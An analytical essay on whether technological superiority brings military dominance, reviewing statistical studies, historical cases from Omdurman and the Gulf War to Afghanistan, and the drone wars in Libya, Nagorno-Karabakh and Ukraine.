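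Beckley offers two reasons why richer countries fight better. They make more advanced and reliable equipment, and have the mechanics, spare parts and civilian industry to keep it running. They also have more skilled people and can afford to train them. The Soviet air force's MiG-21 fighters needed overhauls three times as often as many Western aircraft did, so the Soviets kept much of their equipment in storage and their crews got less practice with it.

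Wealth can improve both an army's machines and its people, so the calculation can't separate their shares of the advantage. Beckley thinks the result supports the view that military power has a material basis. Biddle could accept nearly all of it and reply that wealth helps armies master the modern system.

Beckley also tested military spending per soldier, which is more directly relevant to governments that hope to buy dominance. Higher spending was associated with better ratios when he controlled only for income. When he added the remaining characteristics, the effect of spending disappeared and the effect of income more than doubled. An army can buy weapons much faster than its country can develop the industry and skills to use them well. Fascist Italy outspent Britain, France and the United States on defence in the mid-1930s, but still entered the Second World War with biplanes and 3.5-tonne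 tanks.

The claim that wealth matters more than culture is less secure than the table suggests. When Beckley measured economic development by energy use or by iron and steel production, development no longer had a clear effect once he included culture, and the two cultural pairings regained their clear effects. Steel may be a bad measure of how advanced an economy is, but the answer shouldn't depend so much on which of three reasonable measures a researcher picks.

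Researchers have since collected loss-exchange ratios for many more battles, from wars between 1816 and 1990 that involved more than two countries. In the combined data for these and two-sided wars, sides with greater material capabilities and better troops suffered fewer losses for each loss they inflicted. Whether a side was a democracy made no clear difference.

Together, these studies support a narrower claim than the argument's second step. The armies of rich countries tend to inflict more casualties than they suffer, and they have usually had better equipment, but nobody has shown statistically that the equipment alone would have been enough to produce that result.

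### Wars against insurgents

The advantage of rich, well-equipped armies may not extend to fighting insurgents, who avoid open battle and live among civilians. *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), by Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, examined 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. Governments routinely defeated insurgents in the nineteenth century but much less often in the twentieth. Lyall and Wilson found that the more an army relied on vehicles, the more likely it was to lose.

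They attribute this to what soldiers learn from local people. A nineteenth-century army moved on foot and got much of its food from the surrounding country, so it was in constant contact with the population. Soldiers in armoured vehicles carry their supplies and have much less contact with local people, so they find it harder to tell insurgents from civilians. When they punish the wrong people, they create new insurgents.

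Mechanisation spread at the same time as nationalism, radio and foreign support for rebels, all of which could also have made insurgents harder to beat. Lyall and Wilson allowed for some of these influences and found that foreign support did matter. They also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004, which avoids the problem of comparing different centuries, though two divisions are a very small sample.

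Jonathan Caverley and Todd Sechser took a more favourable view of heavy equipment in *Military Technology and the Duration of Civil Conflict* (2017), finding that civil wars tended to be shorter when the government could combine mechanised ground forces with aircraft. This does not directly contradict Lyall and Wilson's finding, because they studied who won, while Caverley and Sechser studied how long the fighting lasted. A war may be short because the government crushed the rebels or because it gave them what they wanted. Having many vehicles is also different from being able to use them together with aircraft, which is close to Biddle's point about combined arms.

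### What the statistics cannot settle

There are few wars to study, and even fewer independent observations. The 381 battles in Biddle and Long's data come from only 18 of the twentieth century's 46 wars between states, and 85% of them involve the United States, Germany or Israel. Twenty battles between the same two armies in one campaign don't amount to twenty separate tests of a theory. Beckley tried to separate the effect of wealth from other differences between pairs of opponents by adding a variable for every pair. With 64 variables and only a few hundred battles, none of the results were statistically clear.

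Better measures of technology would help, but they are hard to design. A tank that outclasses its opponents in one war may be obsolete ten years later, and its value in any given battle depends on its crew, its ammunition, whether its radio works, and whether the opposing troops have learned to hide from it. A list of weapons doesn't include this information.

A more basic difficulty is that countries choose whether to fight. If both sides know that one has an overwhelming lead, the weaker side will often give way without a war. The wars that do happen tend to be those in which the sides were closely matched or the weaker side cared more about the outcome. Beckley argues that this is why the materially weaker side wins about half the time, and that this win rate is therefore poor evidence about military power. Biddle gives the same problem as one reason for using a simulation, which can include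 battles that sensible governments would have avoided.

How much this distorts the record depends on how well governments judge their chances. Lindley and Schildkraut found that states that started wars won more than 70% of them before 1900, but only about a third since 1945, so leaders evidently don't avoid every hopeless war. The statistics probably still understate the effect of a very large technological lead, because its greatest effect may be to make an opponent concede before anyone fires.

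## Why do some technological leads last and others fade?

The statistics record roughly what weapons an army had on the day of a battle. They contain little information about how it got its lead, or how long the lead lasted once opponents had faced the weapons. Following particular weapons and wars over several years helps explain both.

How long a lead lasts depends heavily on how hard the technology is to copy. Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia bought tens of thousands of modern rifles, some of them from Italy, and his army used them to destroy an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. He could not have bought a fleet and its trained crews so easily. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory predicts this difference.

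An opponent who can't copy a weapon may still find a way around it, often much more cheaply. Troops can dig in against artillery, or move into a city where pilots struggle to find them. The strategist Colin Gray thinks new weapons always provoke such responses, however well their owner has reorganised to use them (*Weapons for Strategic Effect*, 2001).

A lead in training and organisation is harder to copy than a lead in equipment, because a rival can't learn it by taking apart a captured example. But the military that holds it has to keep it up through years of peace.

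Even a permanent technological lead helps a government only if destroying enemy forces brings it closer to its goal. A government that wants to drive an invading army out of a small country can mostly achieve that by destroying the army. But if it wants a foreign population to accept a new government, it may destroy one enemy force after another without getting any closer.

### From gunpowder to the revolution in military affairs

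The idea that war sometimes changes all at once comes from historians of early modern Europe. In a 1955 lecture in Belfast, Michael Roberts argued that a "military revolution" took place between 1560 and 1660. Dutch and Swedish commanders replaced deep squares of pikemen with thinner lines of musketeers who fired in volleys. Volleys required constant drill, drill favoured permanent armies, and larger permanent armies required more taxes and officials. Roberts considered a change in tactics revolutionary if it went on to change the state.

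Geoffrey Parker moved the starting point of the military revolution to fortresses. Cannon could knock down tall medieval walls, so Italian engineers of the early sixteenth century designed low, thick ones with projecting bastions. Attackers then needed long sieges and far more men. In his 1988 book, *The Military Revolution*, Parker also asked how Europeans had come to control about a third of the world's land by 1800. He judged an innovation by whether it explained why armies grew and succeeded overseas. The historian Jeremy Black objected that some of the largest changes came after 1660. A revolution that takes two or three centuries is also hard to distinguish from ordinary change.

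In *Two Historians in Technology and War* (Howard and Guilmartin, 1994), Michael Howard argued that before industrialisation, only social and political change altered warfare fundamentally. Pikes and bows had existed long before foot soldiers used them to defeat mounted knights, but English and Swiss commanders had since become willing to build their armies around peasants. Napoleon's campaigns likewise owed more to the French Revolution than to any invention.

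Soviet officers used the historians' idea to make a forecast. In the 1970s and early 1980s, they wrote about the "reconnaissance-strike complex", a network of sensors, computers and long-range precision weapons that would let a force find a target and hit it within minutes. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, suggested in 1984 that such weapons were approaching the destructive effect of nuclear ones. The Soviets used that comparison as their test. However, the United States was ahead in the computers needed to put the Soviet theory into practice.

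American analysts renamed the idea the *revolution in military affairs*, or RMA. They meant a change in which new technology, operating concepts and organisation together make older ways of fighting uncompetitive. By Andrew Krepinevich's 1994 definition, which Gray quotes, an RMA occurs when this combination "fundamentally alters the character and conduct of conflict". Krepinevich expected military effectiveness to rise dramatically, often tenfold or more.

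Gray objects that this definition assumes new technology is necessary, which the Napoleonic case makes doubtful. He also thinks that no amount of research could prove that a revolution has happened. Historians can count nuclear weapons, but calling them a revolution is a judgement about how much they matter. Narrower questions about each lead are therefore more useful.

### Five cases

| Case | Was there a lead? | Did it last? | Did it achieve the political aim? |
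|---|---|---|---|
| Omdurman, 1898 | Yes, a very large one | Yes, against that opponent | Yes |
| HMS *Dreadnought*, 1906 | Yes, in guns and speed | About three years | Partly |
| France, 1940 | In organisation and in the air, but not in tanks | Two or three years | Against France, but not against Britain |
| Gulf War, 1991 | Yes, in weapons and skill | Yes, in open battle | Yes for Kuwait, less clearly for the region |
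| Vietnam and Afghanistan | Yes | Yes | No |

Britain's *Dreadnought* carried ten 12-inch guns when most battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it about three knots faster. Germany began building its first equivalent in 1907 and had it in service in 1909. Britain stayed ahead by building more ships. At Jutland in 1916, it had 28 dreadnoughts against Germany's 16. Britain lost more ships and more than twice as many men, but the German fleet returned to port and rarely left again.

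Britain wanted control of the sea so that it could blockade Germany and feed itself. Its battleships secured the blockade, but Germany bypassed them with submarines, which sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping in April 1917. The navy's most effective response was organisational. It began escorting merchant ships in convoys, and losses fell.

Germany defeated France in 1940 with about 2,400 tanks against the roughly 4,200 of France and its allies, though the victory is often remembered as a triumph of the tank. Some 1,500 of the German tanks were light models with nothing heavier than a 20 mm cannon. Germany's standard anti-tank gun could not penetrate the frontal armour of the French Char B1.

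Germany did have better aircraft, and its tanks were easier to use together. Most had radios, and in the heavier ones the commander could concentrate on commanding, while in many French tanks he also had to load and fire the gun. Germany grouped its tanks in ten armoured divisions with their own infantry, artillery and engineers, while France spread many of its tanks among infantry units. Gray attributes Germany's victory to its training and doctrine, along with a great deal of luck.

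France signed an armistice after six weeks, but Britain fought on. Hitler had halted his tanks from 24 to 26 May, partly to save them for the next stage of the campaign and partly because he trusted the air force to defeat the Allied troops at Dunkirk. About 338,000 of them escaped. Gray argues that better information would not have prevented this mistake, because ignorance wasn't its main cause.

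The German lead was in methods that others could learn. Soviet theorists had pioneered deep attacks by mechanised forces before Stalin's purges, and the Red Army relearned them while fighting. At Kursk in July 1943, it stopped a German armoured offensive with several belts of prepared defences. In *Transformation*, a review of Biddle's *Military Power*, Owens (2006) makes the related criticism that Germany lost both world wars even though its army was better than its opponents at fighting battles.

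### The Gulf War: forecasts and results

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition prepared to drive it out. Many experts tried to predict the cost. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) collects their estimates:

- In September, the press reported an official estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 American dead and wounded.
- In November, the political scientist Barry Posen predicted 4,000 to 10,000 casualties, with about 1,000 dead at the lower end.
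- In December, Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution used a mathematical model to predict 3,000 to 16,000 casualties, including 1,049 to 4,136 dead.
- In January, the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted fewer than 1,000 American deaths and a victory within a week.

The ground war lasted about 100 hours. Official American losses for the whole war were 148 killed in action and 467 wounded, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016). Losses stayed below the ceiling Mearsheimer had predicted by comparing the quality of the two armies, without using a model. The Dupuy Institute's predecessor, which did use one, also forecast too many casualties.

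The early official figures probably assumed a frontal attack by a smaller force, a plan the coalition later abandoned. That can't be the whole explanation, because in mid-February army planners still expected 20,000 casualties in the first five days. Epstein defended his model to the Los Angeles Times (1991) by saying, "The Iraqis didn't resist." Still, Brookings' *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam* points out that nearly all the scholars correctly predicted a short war with far fewer American casualties than in Korea or Vietnam.

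To supporters of the RMA, the result looked like the reconnaissance-strike complex at work. They thought stealth aircraft and precision bombs had broken the Iraqi army before the ground troops arrived. They expected the side with better information to win future wars, and battles between massed tanks to become rare.

### "Victory Misunderstood"

Five years later, Biddle (1996) disputed this reading in *Victory Misunderstood*, which set out to explain why the coalition had lost only 240 of its 795,000 troops, fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in its 1967 victory was more than ten times as high.

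Biddle's first objection was that too many Iraqis survived the bombing. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks in the area were still intact when the ground attack began, and he estimates that at least 600 of them belonged to units that fought back. The whole German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944.

Better tanks alone can't explain the result either. The US Marines mostly drove 1960s models without the army's advanced sights or armour, yet lost fewer tanks than the army did. At an American training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with the army's best tanks regularly lost mock battles to a highly practised opposing force that simulated Soviet equipment.

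In earlier wars, superior skill had not kept losses as low as the coalition's in the 1991 Gulf War. Biddle concluded that skill and technology had each increased the other's effect. New weapons allowed the coalition to punish Iraqi mistakes far more severely than any earlier army could have.

His main example was the battle of 73 Easting on 26 February 1991, when three American cavalry troops advancing through a sandstorm ran into a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard. The Americans destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one of their own to Iraqi fire.

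The Iraqis made at least two serious mistakes. They had parked their vehicles on the surface behind piles of sand, which didn't stop tank shells and showed the Americans where to aim. Their forward observers also failed to warn them of the attack. After weeks of bombing, many crews had left their vehicles for air-raid shelters, and some mistook the first explosions for another air raid.

Biddle reran this battle in the Janus combat model, correcting the mistakes or removing American advantages. The American force had 68 armoured vehicles. Its thermal sights detected heat, so the Americans could see through the sandstorm. Air supremacy mattered in the model because it had driven Iraqi crews out of their vehicles.

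| Version | Iraqi mistakes | American technology | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical battle, simulated | Poor positions, no warning | Thermal sights, air supremacy | 2 |
| A | None | Thermal sights, air supremacy | Almost 50 |
| B | No warning | Thermal sights, air supremacy | 5 |
| C | Poor positions | Thermal sights, air supremacy | About 2 |
| D | Poor positions | Air supremacy only | 39 |
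| E | Poor positions, no warning | Air supremacy only | 16 |
| F | Poor positions, no warning | Neither | 40 |
| G | Poor positions, no warning | Thermal sights, air supremacy, but a strung-out American formation | More than 25 |

In these results, a weapon's value depends on what the enemy does. When the Iraqis had been careless about their positions and had received no warning, the Americans lost 14 more vehicles without thermal sights than with them. When the Iraqis had been just as careless but had received a warning, the Americans lost about 37 more without the sights. If the effects of technology and skill simply added up, the two figures would be similar.

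Correcting only one mistake barely helped the Iraqis as long as the Americans kept all their technology, because the Americans could still exploit the other. In version A, Iraqi vehicles stayed hidden below ground until their crews saw a target, so the thermal sights could not detect them at long range. Iraqi losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30.

Version A is an extreme case, however. In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, Biddle (1997) explains that Janus gave the Iraqis American standards of skill in everything except the mistakes he had added. Version A therefore pits the Americans against equally skilled crews in Iraqi vehicles. It doesn't show that a moderately better Iraqi army would have done well, and versions B and C suggest it would not have.

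### What Biddle's critics said

In Biddle's summary, the political scientist Daryl Press argued that the coalition had more advantages than it needed, because either better training or better equipment would have been enough on its own. Poorly equipped Marines beat off an Iraqi attack without loss at the Burqan oil field, which suggested that skill was enough. Technology also seemed to be enough at Wadi al-Batin, where the armour of American tanks stopped Iraqi shells at close range.

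Biddle replied that the Marines at Burqan were defending, which usually brings far fewer losses than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored no more than about 11 hits at point-blank range, so the battle is weak evidence of how American armour would fare against good gunners. Even the inaccurate Iraqi gunners destroyed four American tanks. He also objected that Press was explaining why the victory was one-sided, when the puzzle was why losses were lower than in any comparable war.

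That last reply defends the theory by narrowing it. Press may well be right about whether the coalition would have won easily. Biddle's argument is stronger on the losses, but it relies on a comparison with Israel in 1967, and nobody has measured whether the gap in skill was as large then as in 1991.

Other critics, Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts, objected that Biddle had drawn a theory of war from one short battle. Biddle answered that the simulations filled about eight of the article's 40 pages and that most of his evidence came from elsewhere. The mock battles in the Mojave Desert, for instance, also showed what highly skilled troops could do with simulated Soviet equipment. But only the simulations varied the Iraqis' skill while keeping the rest of a real battle the same.

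In *The Perfect Enemy*, Mueller (1995) had already put more weight on the Iraqis' lack of will, arguing that most Iraqi soldiers never intended to fight. He also cites a congressional estimate that only 183,000 of them were in the area when the ground war began, while the official figure for the start of the air campaign was 545,000. His argument fits the conscripts at the border, who surrendered in large numbers, better than it fits the Republican Guard, some of whose units counterattacked at 73 Easting after losing their positions.

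Biddle and Press at least agree that the first accounts gave air power too much credit. Press (2001), in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, concludes that air power was "neither sufficient nor necessary" for the victory. That removes much of the support for the RMA reading, which depended on the idea that bombing had made close combat unnecessary.

### After the Gulf War

The coalition achieved its immediate aim of forcing Iraq out of Kuwait. But Saddam Hussein stayed in power and obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors, and War on the Rocks describes the war's ending as haphazard and harmful to regional stability.

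Rivals studied the American victory in the Gulf War. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), a Chinese military encyclopedia listed control of the electromagnetic spectrum, air attack, deception and logistics among the war's lessons. The list did not include the training of the American troops, which was most worth copying if Biddle is right.

In 2003, the United States still had its lead in open battle and captured Baghdad quickly. Insurgents then avoided open battle and planted roadside bombs.

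### Vietnam and Afghanistan

In Vietnam, the United States had helicopters, jet bombers and electronic sensors that its opponents could not match. It dropped more than twice as many tons of bombs on Indochina as it had in all of the Second World War. About 58,000 Americans died, along with perhaps 250,000 South Vietnamese soldiers. The Vietnamese government later put the number of communist fighters killed at 1.1 million. North Vietnam captured Saigon in April 1975.

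Owens repeats an old story about the Vietnam War that is probably too neat to be true. In 1969, Pentagon analysts supposedly fed all their data on the two sides into a computer and asked when the United States would win. The computer answered, "You won in 1964."

Gray blames the American government for not letting its troops cut North Vietnam's supply route through Laos, and thinks better technology could not have made up for that decision. Invading Laos would have required a large force and risked a wider war, so it isn't clear that trying to cut the route would have worked. Either way, North Vietnam could replace its losses and was willing to keep doing so, while the American public grew less willing to accept its own.

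The Afghan war began well for the United States. The Taliban government fell within about two months in 2001, and many people credited drones and precision bombs. Biddle disagreed, and *Pentagon Gadget Fetish Questioned* (2003) reports his finding that advanced sensors had been only sporadically effective. The Taliban recovered and fought on with rifles and homemade bombs. Over 20 years, about 2,400 American service members died, and researchers estimate that more than 50,000 Taliban and other insurgents did. The Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021.

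The United States kept its technological lead to the end of both wars. Its enemies never needed to match its weapons, because they aimed to outlast the Americans. The Americans aimed to leave behind a government that could survive without them, and killing enemy fighters could at best give them more time to do that.

### Gray and Lindsay on what technology can do

Gray argues that a weapon matters through its *strategic effect*, meaning what its use or threatened use contributes to the government's political purpose. He notes that the striking range of warships grew from about 10 miles in 1910 to about 1,200 in 1960, when American submarines began to carry Polaris nuclear missiles. Navies did not gain power in proportion, because rivals also had nuclear weapons, and land-based missiles and aircraft could do some of the same work.

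Gray lists 17 dimensions of strategy, including technology, politics, geography, logistics, command and the adversary. A force that leads in one can still fail because of another. He argues that even commanders who could see everything across 40,000 square miles could still lose. This is a useful warning but a weak theory, because anyone can explain any result after the event by using 17 factors that all affect one another. Gray makes a similar complaint about the revolution in military affairs.

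The political scientist Jon Lindsay, who served with the US Navy in Iraq, argues in *Information Technology and Military Power* that information technology becomes ever more essential "without, however, providing any lasting decisive advantage on the battlefield". Grossman sets out Lindsay's reasoning in *Book Review*, which introduces a set of reviews of the book.

Lindsay thinks a military information system works best when the problem is stable and the organisation has built clear procedures around it. In the Battle of Britain in 1940, the Royal Air Force had to find German bombers as they approached an island. Radar and about 1,000 observation posts fed reports into a central system that directed RAF fighters. Germany had a much less clearly defined problem and handled its information less well.

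A technological success encourages the enemy to change its behaviour. Established procedures then work less well, so people in the field improvise. For example, American pilots and university programmers created FalconView, a mapping program that ran on ordinary personal computers, when the official planning machines took four people to lift. By 2009, FalconView had 45,000 military users. But improvised systems can be insecure or incompatible with one another, so managers impose common standards, and the cycle begins again. An army can't leave this cycle because it now depends on the technology.

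The 2003 invasion of Iraq illustrates both parts of Lindsay's claim. MIT Technology Review reports that a radar aircraft found a Republican Guard unit moving through a sandstorm, and bombers attacked the unit with satellite-guided bombs. Senior headquarters had an adequate picture of the fighting, but front-line commanders, who most needed to know what was in front of them, complained that theirs was terrible.

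Lindsay's evidence shows how an advantage wears away more convincingly than it shows that every advantage must. Three of his four cases are American, and none of them examines the enemy's information system as closely as the American one. The fourth, the Battle of Britain, lasted only a few months. Even an advantage that brief can be decisive if the enemy gives up before adapting.

### When the gap was large enough

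Omdurman is the strongest case for the opposite view, that better weapons bring dominance. In September 1898, General Herbert Kitchener led about 25,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops against roughly 50,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state, which ruled Sudan. Kitchener's army had modern rifles, artillery, gunboats and Maxim machine guns, while most of the Mahdists had swords, spears or older rifles. About 11,000 Mahdists died that day, compared with fewer than 50 of Kitchener's men.

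Under Lanchester's square law, weapons four times as lethal would have been enough to offset the Mahdists' advantage in numbers. Their great courage made almost no difference, and Kitchener's army killed more than 200 men for each one it lost.

The victory also achieved Britain's aim of controlling the upper Nile and keeping France out. The Mahdist state could not survive the destruction of its army, France withdrew its small expedition within months, and Britain and Egypt governed Sudan until 1956. The Mahdists had little chance of closing the gap in weapons because their enemies controlled the Nile to the north and the main Red Sea port.

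Even here, training, supply and tactics mattered as well as weapons. In 1883 the Mahdists had destroyed an Egyptian army of about 10,000 under a British officer, William Hicks, although it had modern rifles, field guns and machine guns. Its soldiers had little training and ran short of water. Kitchener's Egyptian troops had years of training under British officers, and he built a railway across the desert to supply them. The Mahdists also attacked in daylight over open ground, against the advice of commanders who wanted to attack at night. A night attack might have killed many more of Kitchener's men, but it probably wouldn't have saved the Mahdist state for long.

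Kosovo may be a more recent example. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days without losing anyone in combat, and Serbia withdrew its forces from the province. Malkasian, in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts*, notes that many Americans concluded they could achieve their goals largely through air power, although Kosovar fighters were also active on the ground. By the end, Serbia had also lost Russia's support and faced a possible invasion. Technology's role is therefore harder to isolate than at Omdurman, but NATO could hardly have forced the withdrawal with so few losses without it.

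The technological lead that decided Omdurman for Britain did not carry over to its next opponent. Thirteen months later, Britain went to war with the two Boer republics in southern Africa, which had bought modern rifles from Germany and artillery from Germany and France. Boer riflemen fired from trenches and from behind rocks, and in one week of December 1899 the Boers defeated three British forces. Britain won the war, but it took more than two and a half years, and about 22,000 British soldiers died, most of them from disease.

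## Do the drone wars since 2020 break the historical pattern?

People flew most of the drones in the wars since 2020 by remote control. Those wars are therefore evidence about uncrewed weapons in general, and only indirectly about weapons that choose their own targets.

In earlier wars, a better weapon usually brought dominance only over opponents who stayed exposed to it or could not copy it. Drones would break that pattern if one side had drones that its opponent could not hide from, copy or counter, or if drones let weak forces regularly beat strong ones.

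### Large drones over Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh

In autumn 2020 Azerbaijan defeated Armenia in a 44-day war over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region Armenian forces had held since the early 1990s. Azerbaijan's defence ministry released videos of drones destroying trucks, guns and groups of soldiers, and many commentators said drones had revolutionised warfare.

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) tests that view on three wars. It focuses on drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms at take-off and can fly for many hours, such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2.

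Calcara and colleagues extend Biddle's modern system to the air. They describe air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding, which the more skilled and better-equipped side tends to win. Since the 1960s, radar and guided missiles have made flying extremely dangerous for any aircraft that the enemy can detect. Israel lost 50 aircraft in the first three days of the 1973 war. Attackers therefore fly low, send decoys ahead, or jam enemy radars with radio noise. Air defenders also have to hide, because a radar must send out signals to find an aircraft, and those signals reveal where the radar is.

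They then worked out what should have happened in each war if drones were revolutionary:

- If drones favour the attacker, they should survive over defended territory, hit their targets despite air defences, or destroy the defences themselves.
- If drones make weak forces a match for strong ones, the weaker side should rely on them more, especially when it is close to defeat.
- If drones end close combat, armies should need fewer infantry, and the skill of their soldiers should matter less.

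In Libya, the government in Tripoli fought General Khalifa Haftar's forces in 2019 and 2020. Haftar had more aircraft, and the United Arab Emirates had supplied him with Russian short-range air defences. Turkey gave the government twelve TB2 drones in the summer of 2019, and within a few months Haftar's forces had destroyed almost all of them. By mid-2020 the government had lost 22 of its 24 drones.

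The war turned against Haftar after November 2019, when Turkey also sent surface-to-air missiles, jammers and people trained to use them. The missiles shot down his drones, and the jammers jammed his radars so that the government's drones could fly again. In May 2020 Haftar's crews switched off their radars and used optical sensors, which the jammers could not affect. The crews shot down several drones, but too late to save the campaign.

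Turkish drones also did great damage to the Syrian army around Idlib in early 2020. Turkish forces located Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones, jammed their air defences, and passed targets to artillery as well as drones. When the Syrians stopped using phones and sent messages on paper, the Turks had much more trouble finding them. Islamic State and Syrian rebel groups flew small, improvised drones, but these had little effect on the fighting.

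Azerbaijan had the most success. It converted old An-2 propeller planes into remotely piloted decoys and flew them towards Armenian positions. When Armenian crews switched on their radars to track the decoys, they revealed their own locations, and Azerbaijan attacked them with missiles and loitering munitions. In the first phase of the war, Azerbaijan destroyed about 60 air-defence systems, most of them Soviet designs. Its drones could then operate fairly freely over troops who moved in groups, in daylight and in the open.

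Yet infantry fought the war's most important battle. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces soldiers walked for five days through forests and ravines to reach the city of Shusha, then fought through its streets in fog that kept the drones away. Armenia gave up after the city fell. Azerbaijan was also the stronger side from the start, with a defence budget more than three times Armenia's.

Calcara and colleagues conclude that drones did not generally favour the attacker, that they helped strong forces more than weak ones, and that close combat continued. Drones worked well for forces that combined them with jamming, artillery and skilled crews.

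The conclusion about weak and strong forces is the least secure. Libya's government was losing until Turkey helped it, and then it broke the siege of its capital. Calcara and colleagues count this against the claim that drones level the field between weak and strong forces, because drones alone had failed. But a weak government might conclude that a foreign ally can rescue it without sending a large army. All three cases rest mainly on press reports and open-source analysis, as Calcara and colleagues acknowledge.

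The article, published in spring 2022 soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, advised that drones alone would not make up for inferior conventional forces and suggested that modern war would become more difficult and expensive. Ukraine's experience with large drones fits this fairly well. Its TB2s destroyed Russian vehicles in the first weeks but did much less near the front once Russia had organised its air defences. Small, cheap drones, which the article mostly did not cover, became far more important.

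### Biddle's comparison with the world wars

Biddle applied his theory to Ukraine in *Back in the Trenches*, a 2023 essay in Foreign Affairs, and in a shorter version in Military Times, *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023). He argued that the new weapons had produced familiar results. His first example was tanks, which many people thought drones and guided missiles had made obsolete.

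| Force and period | Tanks lost, as a share of those it had at the start |
|---|---|
| Russia, first 350 days of the invasion | 50–96% |
| Ukraine, first 350 days of the invasion | at least 51% |
| Germany, 1943 | 113% |
| Germany, 1944 | 122% |
| Soviet Union, 1943 | 109% |
| Soviet Union, 1944 | 80% |
| Britain, four days at Amiens, 1918 | 98% |
| Britain, three days of Operation Goodwood, 1944 | more than 30% |

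A share can exceed 100% because factories replaced tanks during the year. The range for Russia is wide because the lower figure counts only losses that analysts confirmed from photographs, while the upper one is Ukraine's claim.

The figure for Amiens is misleading because it counts every tank that was unfit for action, whether or not the enemy had destroyed it. Britain began the battle with about 414 fighting tanks and had only six fit for action on the fifth day, but many of the others had broken down or become stuck, and mechanics could return some of them to service. Without Amiens, Biddle still has the German and Soviet figures, though they are less striking.

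Loss rates can also mislead because they depend on how boldly an army uses its tanks as well as on how dangerous the enemy's weapons are. An army that hides its tanks from drones may report low losses, even though drones have made the tanks much less useful.

Biddle also estimated that Ukrainian artillery had caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First. He described this as steady growth over a century. The estimate relies on Ukraine's own count of Russian casualties and assumes that artillery caused 85% of them. Three wars are also a very small sample for identifying a trend.

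He attributed these modest results to soldiers spreading out and hiding. One volley from an artillery battalion can wipe out a company of 100 soldiers massed in the open. If they spread out along a front of 1,000 yards, the same volley might hit fewer than ten. Scattered soldiers are also poor value as targets, because a guided shell costs about $100,000, too much to spend on two people in a foxhole.

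Biddle based his argument about ground on differences between battles. Ukraine retook about 6,000 square kilometres around Kharkiv in September 2022, but its offensive in the summer of 2023 failed. In *How Russia Stopped Ukraine's Momentum*, he pointed out that drones, satellites and precision weapons were present both times, but the Russian defence had changed from shallow and badly prepared to deep.

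Later fighting supports part of this argument. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed a thinly guarded border into Russia's Kursk region and took about 1,000 square kilometres within a few weeks, although both armies had far more drones by then than at Kharkiv.

But Biddle's point about the cost of guided weapons no longer holds. An FPV drone costs a few hundred dollars, so a pilot can afford to use one, or even several, on a single soldier. The drone can also follow that soldier into a trench or through a doorway. Spreading out still keeps an army from losing a whole company at once, but it no longer makes each soldier too minor a target for a guided weapon.

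### Is Ukraine a revolution in military affairs?

The fall in the price of precision is central to the opposing argument. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defence minister in 2019 and 2020, argues in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026) that the fighting in Ukraine qualifies as an RMA because established ways of fighting no longer produce the results armies expect.

He begins with what he calls "affordable precise mass". After the Gulf War, Western armies bought small numbers of accurate, expensive weapons to replace large numbers of inaccurate ones. Ukraine and Russia now have weapons that are both accurate and numerous. Ukraine reportedly made and used about 4 million drones in 2025. Russia often launches hundreds of long-range attack drones based on Iran's Shahed in one night, and sometimes almost a thousand. Ukraine also has drones that fly 30 to 300 kilometres beyond the front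 to hit depots, headquarters and reserves, a job that armies once left to aircraft and expensive missiles.

Zagorodnyuk also argues that control of the air has become divided. Western armies generally assume that once they have beaten the enemy's aircraft and air defences, their troops can move freely below. Over Ukraine, small drones operate only tens or hundreds of metres above the ground, where fighter aircraft can do little to stop them. A country could control the higher airspace and still lose trucks and soldiers to drones.

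All this has reduced manoeuvre, the movement of large forces to gain an advantage. Ukraine's Delta software combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and soldiers into a shared picture of the battlefield. Ukrainian units can sometimes attack a target within minutes of spotting it. Troops who gather for an attack usually take losses before they meet enemy ground forces, so Russia has largely replaced big formations with assault groups of a few soldiers.

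Zagorodnyuk does not claim that drones have replaced artillery or armour. He expects the weapons to change much more, and leaves later historians to decide whether this was a revolution in military affairs. He observes that earlier revolutions mostly helped attackers, while drones so far seem to help defenders.

Biddle could accept most of these observations, since a few soldiers moving from cover to cover are using an extreme form of the modern system. He and Zagorodnyuk disagree mainly about whether a large change of degree counts as a revolution, which partly depends on the definition. Zagorodnyuk makes a good case that an army without drones would now do badly against one that has them. But because both sides have drones, this doesn't show that drones have given either side the leap in effectiveness that Krepinevich expected.

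### How much of the killing do drones do?

Zagorodnyuk also writes that drone units account for 20% of Ukraine's force personnel but cause over 80% of enemy casualties. He gives no source for either figure. If both are right, the average member of a drone unit causes 16 times as many casualties as the average soldier elsewhere. But this comparison understates what the other soldiers contribute, because infantry hold the ground in front of the drone pilots, and mines and shellfire slow vehicles and make them easier to hit.

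Independent estimates have been somewhat lower. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment, and found that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Fedorov's figure of more than 95%, from September 2026, counts battlefield strikes, many of which may injure nobody. The three figures measure different things, so they do not form a trend.

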